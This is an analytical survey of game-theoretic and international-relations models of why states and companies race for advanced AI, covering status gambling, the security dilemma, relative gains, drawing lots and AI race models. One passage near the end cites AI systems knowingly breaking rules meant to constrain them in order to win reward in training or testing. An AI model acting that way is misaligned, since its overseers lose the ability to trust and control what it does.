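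Their main result is that this final distribution does not depend on where people start, as long as starting incomes are equal enough that fair bets alone could turn them into it. If a government makes starting incomes more equal than the final distribution, people will gamble until the inequality returns. A utilitarian planner, who maximises the sum of everyone's utility, would choose the same unequal distribution, and would take from the poor to give to the rich if nobody could gamble.

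### Whether the gambling is wasteful

Ray and Robson (2012), in *Status, Intertemporal Choice, and Risk-Taking*, take a different view of the benefits. They model families who consume part of their wealth in each generation and invest the rest for their children. Investment has diminishing returns, so poor families catch up with rich ones, and without gambling all families would end up consuming the same amount.

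Suppose everyone has wealth of 100. A bet with a 90% chance of gaining 1 and a 10% chance of losing 9 breaks even on average, and it offers a 90% chance of overtaking everybody who hasn't bet. Everyone is tempted to take it, so equality cannot last. In the long run, each generation starts with equal wealth, gambles, ends up with unequal consumption and leaves equal bequests to its children, who then gamble too. Unlike Robson's earlier model, this one needs no special assumption about how utility curves with rank, because the catching up is enough to make people want to gamble.

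The bets cannot raise average rank. If people are risk-averse over consumption and rank together, banning all gambling would give everyone the same average consumption and rank without the risk. Ray and Robson prove that the long-run outcome is Pareto-inefficient even without this risk aversion, although the best arrangement might then include some gambling.

The two papers differ partly because Becker and colleagues assume a market in status, where anyone who wants a higher position has to buy it at a price that reflects its worth to others. When they instead let status follow automatically from income rank, they too find that gamblers both harm and benefit other people, and that the resulting inequality may be more or less than a planner would choose.

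The models also differ in that everyone in Ray and Robson's society of equals has the middle rank, while in the model with a market somebody always has to take the bottom position. Suppose instead that the people in the two-person example could hold the high position jointly, and that this would multiply each person's utility by some number between 1 and 2. An even split would then beat the best lottery if that number were above about 1.58. The case for gambling therefore depends on joint leadership being much less satisfying than sole leadership, as it did for a party that cared directly about rank.

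### Crime, lotteries and the people at the bottom

All these models except Friedman and Savage's predict that people take more risks when wealth is more equal. Hopkins (2012), in *Inequality and Risk-Taking Behaviour*, notes that the evidence suggests the opposite. Kelly (2000) and Fajnzylber and colleagues (2002) found more crime where inequality was higher, and Wilkinson and Pickett (2009) found the same for violence and a wider range of risky behaviour. The published version (Hopkins 2018) adds a survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries by Falk and colleagues (2015), in which people in more unequal countries were more willing to take risks. Crime is an imperfect measure of willingness to gamble, since people also steal because they are poor, but the survey measured it more directly, using choices between lotteries and sure payments.

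The models also seem to be wrong about who gambles. They predict that people in the middle of the wealth distribution take the most risk, but studies of sport and finance find that those who have fallen behind do. In the United States, demand for lottery tickets is highest among people with low incomes.

Hopkins keeps the status competition but separates inequality in starting wealth from inequality in the rewards people compete for. People can gamble before spending part of their wealth to compete in a tournament with ranked rewards. More equal starting wealth still encourages gambling, because it makes the competition tighter. More unequal rewards also encourage it, especially among the poorest. In one example, starting wealth is spread evenly between 1 and 5. Nobody wants to gamble if rewards range from 0.25 to 0.75, but if they range from 0.1 to 0.9, the poorest 36% do (those with wealth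 below about 2.44). Countries with very unequal rewards could therefore have more gambling and, as a result, more unequal wealth.

This reconciles the theory with the evidence, but nobody has yet tested it by measuring rewards separately from wealth. It also changes what the theory implies for AI, because the gap between the prizes for first and last place then matters more than how evenly matched the rivals are.

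### From a crowd to a handful of rivals

These models describe large populations, while only a few states and companies could plausibly control advanced AI. This is a serious problem for Robson's model and for Ray and Robson's. In a large population, a small win is tempting because it moves the winner past many people at once. A government with one rival gains no rank from a small win unless the two are almost level. Ray and Robson also assume that anyone can buy a fair bet from a gambling industry, and note that with a finite number of people, total winnings may not equal total losses. Two governments could bet only against each other or on something uncertain, such as a risky line of research.

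Having few players may also make restraint easier. One person in a crowd who stops gambling is overtaken by the others, but two governments can see that when one rises the other falls, and they can discuss stopping. The models cannot predict whether they would succeed because, as Hopkins acknowledges, this literature does not treat gambling as a strategic game, in which each player chooses a bet while anticipating the others' bets.

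The argument of Becker and colleagues holds up better because it works with two people. Applied to AI, it requires that being first makes resources more valuable. That is plausible for a government that could use its AI as it liked if it led alone but would need a partner's consent if it shared the lead. It is less plausible for a company's outside investors, because a dollar of profit is worth the same to them whether the company comes first or second. Even where the argument applies, it supports a limited gamble like the 80/20 one, in which the loser keeps something. It also predicts that a front-runner with a big enough lead will refuse any lottery.

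Becker and colleagues' claim that gambling is efficient does not apply to AI, because nobody sells first place. They show that an indirect market would work as well as a direct one if people gained status by owning more of something useless and in fixed supply. Gold and diamonds come close, and buying them mostly moves money from one person to another. But AI developers compete with chips, data centres and models, which are useful and not in fixed supply. Becker and colleagues accept that competing for status through goods that people can produce wastes resources, so on this point AI is closer to Ray and Robson's model.

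The models may apply more directly to the people who run AI companies. Becker and colleagues suggest that richer people seldom buy lottery tickets because they have better ways to gamble, such as starting a company. A wish to gamble would explain why so many people found start-ups even though the average reward is lower than cautious people should demand. If so, founders are more likely than most people to want a chance at the top. But Ray and Robson mention a simpler explanation, that people who choose risky careers overestimate their chances of success.

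Finally, the winner of a contest for advanced AI might end the competition for good. In Ray and Robson's model, a gambler who loses still leaves the same bequest as everyone else, so the next generation starts level, but a state that lost control of AI to a rival might never get a second chance. A terrible outcome for the loser gives a party with a guaranteed share a reason to keep it, as the 100/0 row of the table shows. A party that is behind and has no such guarantee expects the terrible outcome anyway, so it has more reason to gamble. Hopkins shows that if last place is bad enough, those heading for it will gamble however rich they are in absolute terms, and that a decent minimum reward for last place gives them less reason to do so.

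## Relative power as a means to security

The economic models of status leave out the fear that a much stronger rival could take away a country's independence. This fear is the main alternative explanation for behaviour that looks like a wish to be first, and political scientists have analysed it since 1950.

### How states that want only safety come to compete

John Herz named the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He thought it arises wherever groups live side by side with no authority above them, a condition that international relations scholars call anarchy. Each group arms to protect itself, which alarms its neighbours and leads them to arm too. Since no group ever feels entirely secure, this cycle has no natural end.

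Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, compares states to the hunters in a story by Rousseau, who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Every hunter would rather have a share of the stag than a rabbit, but one who suspects that another will chase a rabbit is better off chasing one too. States have further reasons for suspicion, because a leader who wants peace cannot bind the next leader, and the equipment that protects one country often threatens another. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also seize Germany's colonies and stop its trade. The British recognized the threat from the German fleet but often overlooked the threat their own fleet posed to Germany.

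In 1903, W. G. Nicholson advised Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence on a possible railway race with Russia near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain a defensive advantage if only it built a line, and Russia would gain an offensive advantage if only it did. If both built, the advantages would cancel out, and Britain would have spent a lot of money for no gain. Nicholson concluded that Britain should build. Jervis points out that Nicholson never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build. People who argue that their country must build advanced AI because a rival will build it are reasoning in the same way, and they may also be overlooking the possibility that neither country builds it.

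How much a state has to fear depends on what happens to it if others take advantage of its restraint. If it would survive, it can wait to see what its rivals do. Otherwise, it must act at the first sign of danger. Americans disagreed about which position they were in when they argued over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States would be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead for a time, while supporters thought catastrophe would then be all but certain. They could have disagreed about this even if neither side cared much about being first for its own sake. Much of the disagreement over racing to build AI is similar, with one side expecting the leader to gain a decisive strategic advantage and the other expecting a lead that rivals could tolerate.

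### Attack, defence and advanced AI

Jervis argues that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether attack or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its territory than to protect one's own. The other is whether states can distinguish preparations for defence from preparations for attack. Together they give four possible worlds:

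| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Most dangerous: states that want only safety behave like aggressors | The dilemma remains, but rivals can often be safe at the same time |
| **Preparations look different** | No dilemma, but aggression is possible and gives some warning | Safest: states can protect themselves without alarming others |

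Under this scheme, nuclear missiles on submarines are defensive when neither side can protect its cities, because they are useful mainly for retaliation. Missile defences and methods of finding submarines are offensive, because a state that had them could attack without fearing retaliation. The United States and the Soviet Union accordingly agreed to give up most missile defence in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. *Fear Factor* (Glaser 2024) cites the treaty as a case in which restraint served insecure states better than competition would have. The treaty is also some evidence that neither government was set on dominance, since a government that was would be reluctant to promise to stay vulnerable. The evidence is weaker if neither expected its defences to work, because each would then have given up little by signing.

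Offensive and defensive uses of advanced AI are hard to tell apart, so it does badly on the second variable. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga complained in the disarmament talks between the world wars that a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The distinction is even harder to observe with an AI model. A government could use the same model to find and repair flaws in its own software or to find and exploit flaws in a rival's, and a data centre looks much the same from outside in either case.

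The first variable is harder to judge. AI would favour defence if it let states repair their software faster than attackers could break into it. It would favour attack if it could track every missile submarine, because the leading state could then destroy its rival's means of retaliation. If a decisive strategic advantage is possible, it would also favour attack for the state that gains it. But if nuclear forces stay secure against a rival with better AI, the state in second place can still deter an invasion and has less reason to race. The extent to which fear can explain the competition therefore depends on a technical forecast, and two governments with identical preferences could reach opposite conclusions about whether to race.

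States act on their beliefs about the balance between attack and defense, and those beliefs may be wrong. European leaders before 1914 thought that attack had a large advantage, but trenches and machine guns gave the advantage to defenders. Historians have asked whether Germany went to war to become a world power or to protect its existing position. Jervis thinks the question is partly misleading, because war seemed the best way to do both. A government that expects AI to be decisive could likewise race for both reasons.

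### The debate over relative gains

In the 1980s and early 1990s, scholars argued about whether this kind of fear stops states from making deals that would benefit them all. The realist Kenneth Waltz had claimed that insecure states considering a deal must ask who will gain more, since a partner might use its larger gain against them. Robert Keohane and other liberal institutionalists thought that states care mostly about their own gains, and that the main obstacle to cooperation is the fear of being cheated, which international institutions can reduce. Joseph Grieco replied in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that the institutionalists had misunderstood what realists mean by anarchy. He described states as "defensive positionalists" that care more about protecting their position relative to others than about gaining as much as possible.

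Defensive positionalists object to being behind others but don't need to be ahead. So even if Grieco is right that states are defensive positionalists, his theory gives no reason to expect them to give up an even split and gamble for sole control of AI. It does predict that they will haggle over any split that leaves them behind.

Duncan Snidal argued in 1991 that concern about relative gains matters much less when there are more than two states. Suppose three states have 10 units each, and a deal between the first two would add 2 units to the first and 3 to the second. The first state would fall one unit behind its partner but move two ahead of the third. If it refused, the second state might make the deal with the third instead, leaving the first behind both. Mosher (2003), in *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases*, objects that such results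 depend on two unstated and inaccurate assumptions. Grieco likewise complained, in an exchange with Powell and Snidal published as *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), that Snidal's assumptions let him avoid the realist argument.

The dispute matters less for AI because Snidal accepted that relative gains impede cooperation between two states. He also allowed that they could affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are much more important than the rest. If only the United States and China have a serious chance of building the most advanced AI, the presence of nearly 200 other countries would probably do little to make cooperation between them easier.

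*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2025), an essay by a political scientist, makes a more basic objection. When two states divide something fixed, one can get more only if the other gets less, so all gains are relative. This is true of shares in an AI, so only offers that change the total, not haggling over percentages, can show whether a government wants more AI or more than its rival.

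The essay also questions the standard argument that states will cooperate because they expect to deal with each other again. If one side can eliminate the other, there may be no later dealings, so a state that expects AI to give its rival this power has little reason to give up an advantage now for the sake of future cooperation.

### Refusing a good deal without caring about rank

*Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell 1991) traces a state's concern for relative gains to the constraints it faces, above all whether others can use force against it. Earlier scholars had mostly explained the disagreement over absolute and relative gains by assuming that states have different preferences. States in Powell's model want only absolute gains, but they will refuse a deal that benefits them if a rival could use its larger gain to attack them.

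In a hypothetical case, states A and B have 10 units each, and each cares only about its own expected total. A proposed deal would give A 2 more units and B 6 more. If neither could use force, A would sign, because it would have 12 units instead of 10.

Now suppose that either state can start a war afterwards. The winner takes everything, and each side loses 3 units by fighting. Without the deal, each has an even chance of winning, so war is worth 0.5 × 20 − 3 = 7 to each, and neither attacks. With the deal there are 28 units to fight over, and B's lead of 16 to 12 might give it an 80% chance of winning. War is then worth 0.8 × 28 − 3 = 19.4 to B, which is more than the 16 it already has. B therefore attacks, which leaves A with an expected 0.2 × 28 − 3 = 2.6.

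| Deal | Cost of war to each side | Does B attack? | A's expected total | Does A accept the deal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | No | 10 | – |
| 2 for A, 6 for B | 3 | Yes | 2.6 | No |
| 2 for A, 6 for B | 8 | No | 12 | Yes |
| 4 for A, 4 for B | 3 | No | 14 | Yes |

A still does better by refusing the deal, even if it could buy off the attack instead of fighting. B would want at least the 19.4 it expects from war, which would leave A with no more than 8.6.

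A refuses the 2/6 deal when war costs 3 units but accepts it when war costs 8, even though its preferences are the same. To an outsider who saw only the refusal, A would seem to be turning down free gains out of envy. But a state that cared about the gap itself would refuse the deal at any cost of war, because the deal would put it 4 units behind. So one way to find out why a state objects to a rival's larger share is to make that share harder to use against it and see whether the objection remains.

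Grieco called this model constructive but thought it ignored other reasons why states are sensitive to relative gains. The model doesn't rule out those reasons, but it shows that a state can act as if it cared about rank when it doesn't, so acting that way is poor evidence that a state cares about rank.

### A share that changes the next bargain

A share of an advanced AI would be useful in itself and would probably also strengthen its owner in later negotiations. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) analyses this kind of good, with territory as the main example. In the model, two states divide territory again in every period. State 1 proposes a division, and State 2 either accepts it or starts a war that eliminates one of them. Each state's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous period, so if State 2 concedes territory,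 it is less likely to win a war in the next period.

Fearon finds that State 2 usually gives way a little at a time instead of fighting. Suppose that each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, and that war would cost State 2 the equivalent of one period of holding everything. If a state's chance of winning a war equals its share, State 1 can take one percentage point per period. From an even split, State 2 has nothing left after about 50 periods, although it preferred each concession to war at the time. If shares had no effect on military strength, State 2 would concede more at first, giving up 10 points at once, but it would then keep the remaining 40%.

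The outcome depends on how much a state's share of territory affects its chance of winning. If each extra percentage point of territory adds only half a point to that chance, and the other numbers are unchanged, the two states end up at 70/30 almost wherever they start. The split favours State 1 only because it makes all the offers. If each point of territory instead adds two points to the chance of winning, there is a tipping point at 40/60. State 1 eventually takes everything if it starts with more than 40%. If it starts with less, it has to keep making concessions until it is left with 10%, when State 2 would lose more by fighting for the remaining territory than that territory is worth.

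If AI works like the last case, a government that would be content with a permanent 35% share could still reasonably refuse it, because it would expect to be pushed below that. The same argument can apply to companies. Fearon mentions firms that divide a market under the threat of a price war, which would favor the firm with more customers. An AI developer that needs today's revenue to fund its next model may resist a smaller share for this reason.

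These bargains stay peaceful because State 1 can always demand a concession too small for State 2 to fight over. That stops being true if State 1's odds of winning a war jump at some threshold, as they might when it gains a river crossing or the Golan Heights. State 1 would like to promise not to exploit the jump, but it would have a strong incentive to break that promise. This commitment problem can lead State 2 to fight over a tiny concession. Shares of AI could have a similar threshold, where a principal gains a majority of the votes or enough computing power to train the next system alone. Rivals who had traded ten percentage points elsewhere without fighting might then fight over the two points around that threshold.

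Fearon assumes that states are not risk-seeking, since leaders usually put the survival of the regime and its territory first. The assumption is reasonable, but it excludes winner-take-all preferences. The model can therefore show that fear is enough to produce relentless pressure for a larger share, but it can't rule out that states applying this pressure also want to be first.

A front-runner may refuse an even split because it expects to get more by competing, even if it doesn't care about rank. Powell (1996) argues that the risk of war depends on the difference between how states currently divide the benefits and how power is distributed between them. Suppose a country has an 80% chance of winning a race for AI, and racing would use up resources worth a tenth of the prize. If the value it places on a share is proportional to the share's size, racing is worth 70% of the prize to it, so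 it will turn down a guaranteed half. To test whether it cares about rank, one would have to offer it more than 70%.

### What would separate fear from ambition

A fully protected share would satisfy a party that seeks only safety but not one that wants to lead. Real safeguards might fail, so the test has to allow for that doubt. Suppose the party that seeks safety values every safe outcome at 1 and every outcome in which a rival dominates it at 0. It can enter a contest for control, which it has an even chance of winning, or accept a share with safeguards that would fully protect it if they held. It should accept the share, however small, whenever it thinks the safeguards are more than 50% likely to hold. A party that wants to be the sole leader values the share at 0 whatever the safeguards.

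| Choice | Wants only safety | Wants to be sole leader |
|---|---|---|
| 30% share with safeguards 95% likely to hold, or a contest | Takes the share (0.95 against 0.5) | Competes (0 against 0.5) |
| The same share, or a fair draw for full control | Takes the share (0.95 against 0.5) | Takes the draw (0 against 0.5) |
| 50% share with safeguards 40% likely to hold, or a contest | Competes (0.4 against 0.5) | Competes (0 against 0.5) |

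The bottom row is the usual situation in international politics, which is why the two motives are so hard to tell apart. Jervis writes that when safety requires expansion, states that would happily give up expansion in return for guarantees of safety must still act like aggressors. Their willingness has "no implications for their behavior" because nobody can offer the guarantees. The question of why rivals who distrust each other also fail to agree on a draw is separate, and concerns commitment and the structure of races.

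A party's chance of winning the race also affects how to interpret its refusal of a share. A party with an 80% chance should reject any safeguards it thinks are less than 80% likely to hold, while one with a 20% chance should accept even safeguards it considers quite unreliable. A front-runner's refusal is therefore weak evidence about its motives. It would be stronger evidence if the party furthest behind refused a well-protected share.

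Japan's position at the London naval conference of 1930 shows what a demand driven by fear can look like. Japan wanted 70% as many heavy cruisers as the United States, and the Americans offered 60%. A Japanese spokesman said that a ratio of 60% instead of 70% would make an American attack possible, and that the Japanese people would suspect the United States of wanting to keep that option. American naval officers agreed that the 60% ratio would endanger Japan's supremacy in its home waters. A country that cared only about being first would have seen no difference between the two ratios, since both left it second. But Japan may have asked for 70% because it had no hope of 100%, so the episode shows that Japan cared about safety but doesn't rule out that it also cared about rank.

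The test also depends on what a government means by safety. Jervis quotes a French spokesman who said in 1930 that security included the world's respect for a people and everything else that made up "the grandeur, the life itself, of the nation". Two states that define security this broadly will clash, because each needs some degree of leadership to feel safe. No safeguard on a shared AI could satisfy both. In practice they have a positional preference, even if they sincerely call it a need for security.

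Some governments that are safe from attack might still want a lead in AI because it would give them more influence in disputes with other states. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models arms as a way to deter attack, take territory, and influence how states settle other disputes. A government that neither feared invasion nor cared about rank could therefore still refuse a protected share of AI because it wanted more leverage over trade or borders. To rule this out, the offer would have to protect the government's interests in those disputes as well as its survival.

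Companies are easier to test than states in one respect, because a court could enforce a company's contractual right to its share, and nothing protects a state's share in that way. If a developer turned down a share that was large, legally enforceable and worth more than it could expect from competing, fear of being crushed by a rival would be a poor explanation for the refusal.

### States that may want status for itself

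Some political scientists, prominently William Wohlforth (2009) and Jonathan Renshon (*Fighting for Status*), think that fear explains only part of the competition and that states also pursue standing for its own sake. On this view, the French spokesman wanted France to be great and called that aim security because it was the most respectable word available.

Glaser draws a related distinction between greedy states and insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by building up military advantages and showing resolve. The same policy can make an insecure state more frightened and more dangerous, so anyone facing one has to consider the security dilemma. Offering a greedy rival a generous share of AI might strengthen it for a later bid for control, while trying to outbuild a frightened rival might produce the race that both wanted to avoid. Greed in this sense is broader than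 a desire for status, however, because a state may want territory or wealth and not mind who ranks above it.

Many realists reply that competition needs no such explanation. Rosato (2026), in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost always makes them compete. *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy* (2026) treats great-power competition as endemic to the modern system of industrialised states and traces it over 226 years. If these realists are right, one would expect any two great powers to compete over AI, and a long record of similar rivalries is not evidence that states enjoy being first.

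This reply weakens the claim that rivalry proves a desire for status more than it weakens the claim that some states have such a desire. If fear is always present and nearly always leads to competition, ambitious and frightened states will nearly always behave alike, and few historical cases could distinguish them. The realist account also has trouble explaining changes in behaviour. Anarchy was the same in 1972 as in the years before and after, so it cannot by itself explain why the superpowers limited missile defence then. Jervis's two variables explain such changes better because they can vary while anarchy stays constant.

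Realists can also explain some concern for prestige as a means to safety. During the Cold War, some Americans wanted to match Soviet missile numbers even though the United States could already retaliate after any attack. They worried that other countries would see a smaller arsenal as a sign that the United States was no longer willing to pay for world leadership. Jervis replied that other countries had learned largely from Americans to treat the numbers as important. If the United States consistently said extra missiles were useless, he argued, a Soviet lead would bring little political advantage.

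His proposal suggests a way to distinguish the two kinds of concern for prestige. If everyone stopped paying attention to AI rankings, a government that wants to top them only because others read them as a measure of strength should be glad, while one that wants the honour of being first would lose what it was competing for.

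## Why rivals race instead of drawing lots

A party that wants only to be first gains nothing from a guaranteed half of a shared AI, but it should still prefer drawing lots for first place to racing for it. Suppose a race between two evenly matched rivals has a 15% chance of ending in a catastrophe that leaves neither in control. Each then wins with probability 0.5 × 0.85 = 0.425. If they toss a coin instead, and the winner takes enough time and care to avoid the catastrophe, each wins with probability 0.5. Unequal rivals also do better by drawing lots. If one of them would win 60% of the races that end safely, racing gives them chances of 51% and 34%, so drawing lots at 60/40 odds is better for both.

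A race also uses up resources. Economists often model this as an all-pay contest, in which players lose what they spend on competing whether or not they win. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) explains that identical players in the standard version spend as much, on average, as they can expect to win. A coin toss would give each of two such players half the prize on average, without the spending. The model exaggerates the waste in AI, where companies sell much of what they build along the way, and a race might also bring useful AI sooner. But these benefits would have to be large to outweigh a 15% risk of catastrophe.

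### The same puzzle in war

States hardly ever settle a serious dispute by lot, and they often fight even though fighting does great harm to both sides. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why they don't agree beforehand on a settlement both would prefer to fighting. In his example, two parties can divide $100 by agreement, or each can pay $20 to fight for all of it with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth $50 − $20 = $30 on average to each, so both do better with any division that gives each more than $30. The cost of fighting creates this range of possible bargains, and a dislike of risk widens it.

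Fearon assumes, as in his model of territory, that neither side is risk-seeking. He compares a risk-seeking leader to a compulsive gambler and doubts that there have been many, though he allows that Hitler may have been one. A winner-take-all preference would rule out every division in the range, because a party that wants the whole $100 sees little value in $69. But that party would still rather toss a coin for the $100 than pay $20 to fight for it at the same odds. Risk-seeking parties therefore have the same reason as others to avoid the contest, provided they can bargain over lotteries as well as shares.

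Fearon suggests lotteries for prizes that the parties can't divide. He reports that Mafia families have used them to allocate construction contracts and so avoided wars with each other. Governments find such arrangements harder. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne, and the two candidates could in principle have reigned in alternate years. Fearon thinks alternating would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. A government that let a coin toss decide who controls AI would have similar trouble justifying the decision to its voters or generals.

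### When both sides expect to win

Suppose each side believes that it would win 70% of the races that end safely. Each then puts its chance of winning safely at 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5%. Neither will accept a draw that gives it a smaller chance, and no draw can give both sides 59.5%.

Rivals who are only mildly overconfident should still prefer a fair coin toss to racing. With a 15% risk of catastrophe, the toss is better as long as neither side puts its chances of winning above about 59%, and with a 30% risk the limit rises to about 71%. The severity of the catastrophe also matters, because the figure of 0.595 treats it as no worse than losing. If each side thinks the catastrophe is as far below losing as winning is above it, racing is worth only 0.595 − 0.15 = 0.445, compared with 0.5 for the coin toss, so both should accept the toss even though both still expect to win the race. Convincing rivals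 of the danger could therefore lead them to accept a coin toss even if they remain overconfident.

In theory, two fully rational parties with the same information should agree on who would probably win. Fearon therefore attributes their disagreement to secrets, which they don't share because they have reasons to mislead each other. A laboratory bargaining over its odds in a lottery would want to overstate its lead, and proving the lead might reveal the methods behind it. Fearon accepts that real leaders may also disagree because the question is too complicated for them, or because they believe their own patriotic speeches. Complexity is likely to matter in AI. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that current measurements of its capabilities are imprecise and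 often wrong.

### Why the loser might not stop

In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell argued that states fight over a prize they can't divide because, even if they agree on the odds of a lottery, they can't commit themselves to accept its result. Both would rather award the prize by lottery, at odds that match their chances in a war, than fight for it, so indivisibility alone can't explain why they fight.

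The loser of a draw for AI gets nothing if it keeps its word, but has a 0.425 chance of winning if it restarts the race. The winner can foresee this and can't risk building slowly and carefully, so the two may end up in the race they meant to avoid. Penalties would deter cheating less than usual, because a party that cares only about being first has already lost everything it values and would risk almost any penalty for another chance. An agreement with such a party therefore has to ensure that cheating fails.

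As with a share, a court could enforce a draw between companies, if competition law allowed it, but not one between states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to break any treaty that halts AI development unless the threat of force backs it, because each will suspect the others of working in secret. The paper proposes relying on the threat of sabotage. This suits a draw badly because, although the winner could use sabotage to stop the loser from restarting its project, the loser could also use it to wreck the winner's.

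Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful about a treaty under which nobody builds superintelligence. They accept an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman that arms control usually fails because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating also expose military secrets. But they think inspectors could recognise a superintelligence project without learning much else, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites can see. Recognising one would become harder if developers learned to spread training over many sites or to use much less computing power.

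Drawing lots would be harder to police than a ban. Inspectors would have to let one side build while keeping the other side's chips idle, and the losing side would know it would soon be at its rival's mercy. Katzke and Futerman argue that a ban needs little enforcement because each state prefers restraint as long as it trusts the other to hold back. That reasoning doesn't apply to the loser of a draw, whose rival is allowed to build.

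### A prize that has to be earned

A draw can award control of an AI, but it may not bring the admiration that some parties want from being first, because the winner was only lucky. Suppose a fraction h of the value of first place depends on having earned it. Winning a draw is then worth 1 − h, so an even chance of winning is worth 0.5 × (1 − h), which is less than the 0.425 from racing if h is above 0.15. More generally, an evenly matched party that regards catastrophe as no worse than losing will race if h is larger than the risk of catastrophe. A founder who mainly wanted to be remembered as the inventor of superintelligence would therefore accept a very high risk.

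Fearon sets aside the related case of states that enjoy fighting for its own sake. Wanting to earn a victory is not quite the same as enjoying the race, but it also makes drawing lots unattractive. The rivals might still agree on a safer contest. In 1829 the Liverpool and Manchester Railway held trials at Rainhill to find the best locomotive design, and the builders of *Rocket* won. AI developers could compete for credit under agreed rules and settle control separately, but only if they valued the credit without the control.

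### Which obstacles AI could remove

Advanced AI might make a draw enforceable. Rendall and colleagues mention the possibility that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most capable people, would let countries make binding commitments and help them monitor agreements. Two rivals could build one system together and design it to serve whichever of them won a coin toss at the end. The loser would have no separate project to restart, and the system could prevent the loser from starting one. An AI that both sides trusted might also reduce overconfidence by examining both sides' secrets and reporting only each side's odds of winning a race, though it could not make a lucky win feel earned.

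An AI capable of enforcing the deal might not exist until the race was nearly over, and by then the front-runner would want much better odds than it would have accepted at the start. Both sides would also have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the system and that it would follow its instructions. Rendall and colleagues cite recent cases in which AI systems knowingly broke rules meant to constrain them to earn a reward in training or testing. An enforcer with the same fault could cause the loss of control that the draw was supposed to prevent.

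### What the race models assume about winning

Several formal models describe how AI races go wrong, and each needs a measure of how much better it is to win than to see a rival win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) call this measure enmity in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its AI is safe with a probability equal to its safety level. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity. At e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, so it values only winning.

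Suppose the maximum capability is 1, and no team knows how capable it or any other team is. Two teams with an enmity of 1 each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the chance is 80%. If the enmity between two teams falls to 0.5, both take full precautions and the chance of disaster falls to zero.

In this model, more information increases the risk of disaster. If the two teams with an enmity of 1 learn their own capabilities, or each other's as well, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak, or that its rival is close behind, cuts more corners. Openness about capabilities could reduce overconfidence and help rivals agree on the odds for drawing lots, but it would increase the danger if they raced anyway.

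Katzke and Futerman model the race as a trust dilemma, like Rousseau's stag hunt, in which each state prefers to hold back if its rival does and to race if its rival races. They give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their table reverses these last two payoffs, but only this order fits their description.) With these numbers, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so even poor verification could be enough.

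That conclusion depends on valuing a solo win at only 2. Katzke and Futerman justify the low value by citing the risks of war, of losing control of the AI, and of whoever controls it overthrowing the winner's own democracy. They also assume that states want to survive and are not seeking hegemony. If a state valued a solo win at 12, it would race even against a rival that was certain to hold back. Two such states would be in a prisoner's dilemma: each would do better by racing whatever the other did, but both would prefer that neither raced.

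Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model a race between two identical countries without fixing the value of winning. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and a faster one with fewer precautions. Exactly one develops AGI first and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a positive payoff B from using the technology once it exists. They find that the countries are more likely to accelerate when the advantage of being first outweighs the perceived risks. When the risks are greater, the countries may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model gives both countries the same beliefs, so overconfidence can't explain why they race. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also from RAND, adds risks that accumulate over time and suggests that these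 could create conditions for cooperation.

The model by Roussel and colleagues comes closest to the choice between racing and drawing lots. A safe win has a payoff of 1, a safe loss has a payoff of 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and a catastrophe has a payoff of −C, where C can be greater than 1. A state that races improves its chance of finishing first, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. A state that pauses takes full precautions and can still win. If both pause, one of them eventually wins safely, with odds that depend on their capabilities, so a mutual pause has the same payoffs as drawing lots at those odds.

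For evenly matched states with W = 1, a mutual pause is worth 0.5 to each and a mutual race is worth 0.425 − 0.15C, so both prefer the pause, as they would prefer the coin toss. But when there is little uncertainty about the technology, a state that cheats by racing while the other pauses raises its chance of finishing first from 50% to 82%. After allowing for the risk, cheating is worth about 0.69 − 0.12C, which is more than 0.5 unless C is at least 1.59. Neither state can therefore trust the other to pause unless the catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as far below losing as winning is above it.

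Roussel and colleagues name four possible situations. Their formulas give these ranges of C for W = 1 and little technological uncertainty:

| Situation | What the states do | C if evenly matched | C if one has a 90% chance of winning when both pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Both race | Below 1.59 | Below 0.97 |
| Subversion | The front-runner pauses and the laggard races | Never | 0.97 to 3.66 |
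| Trust | Both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race | 1.59 to 8.86 | Never |
| Safe Harmony | Both pause | Above 8.86 | Above 3.66 |

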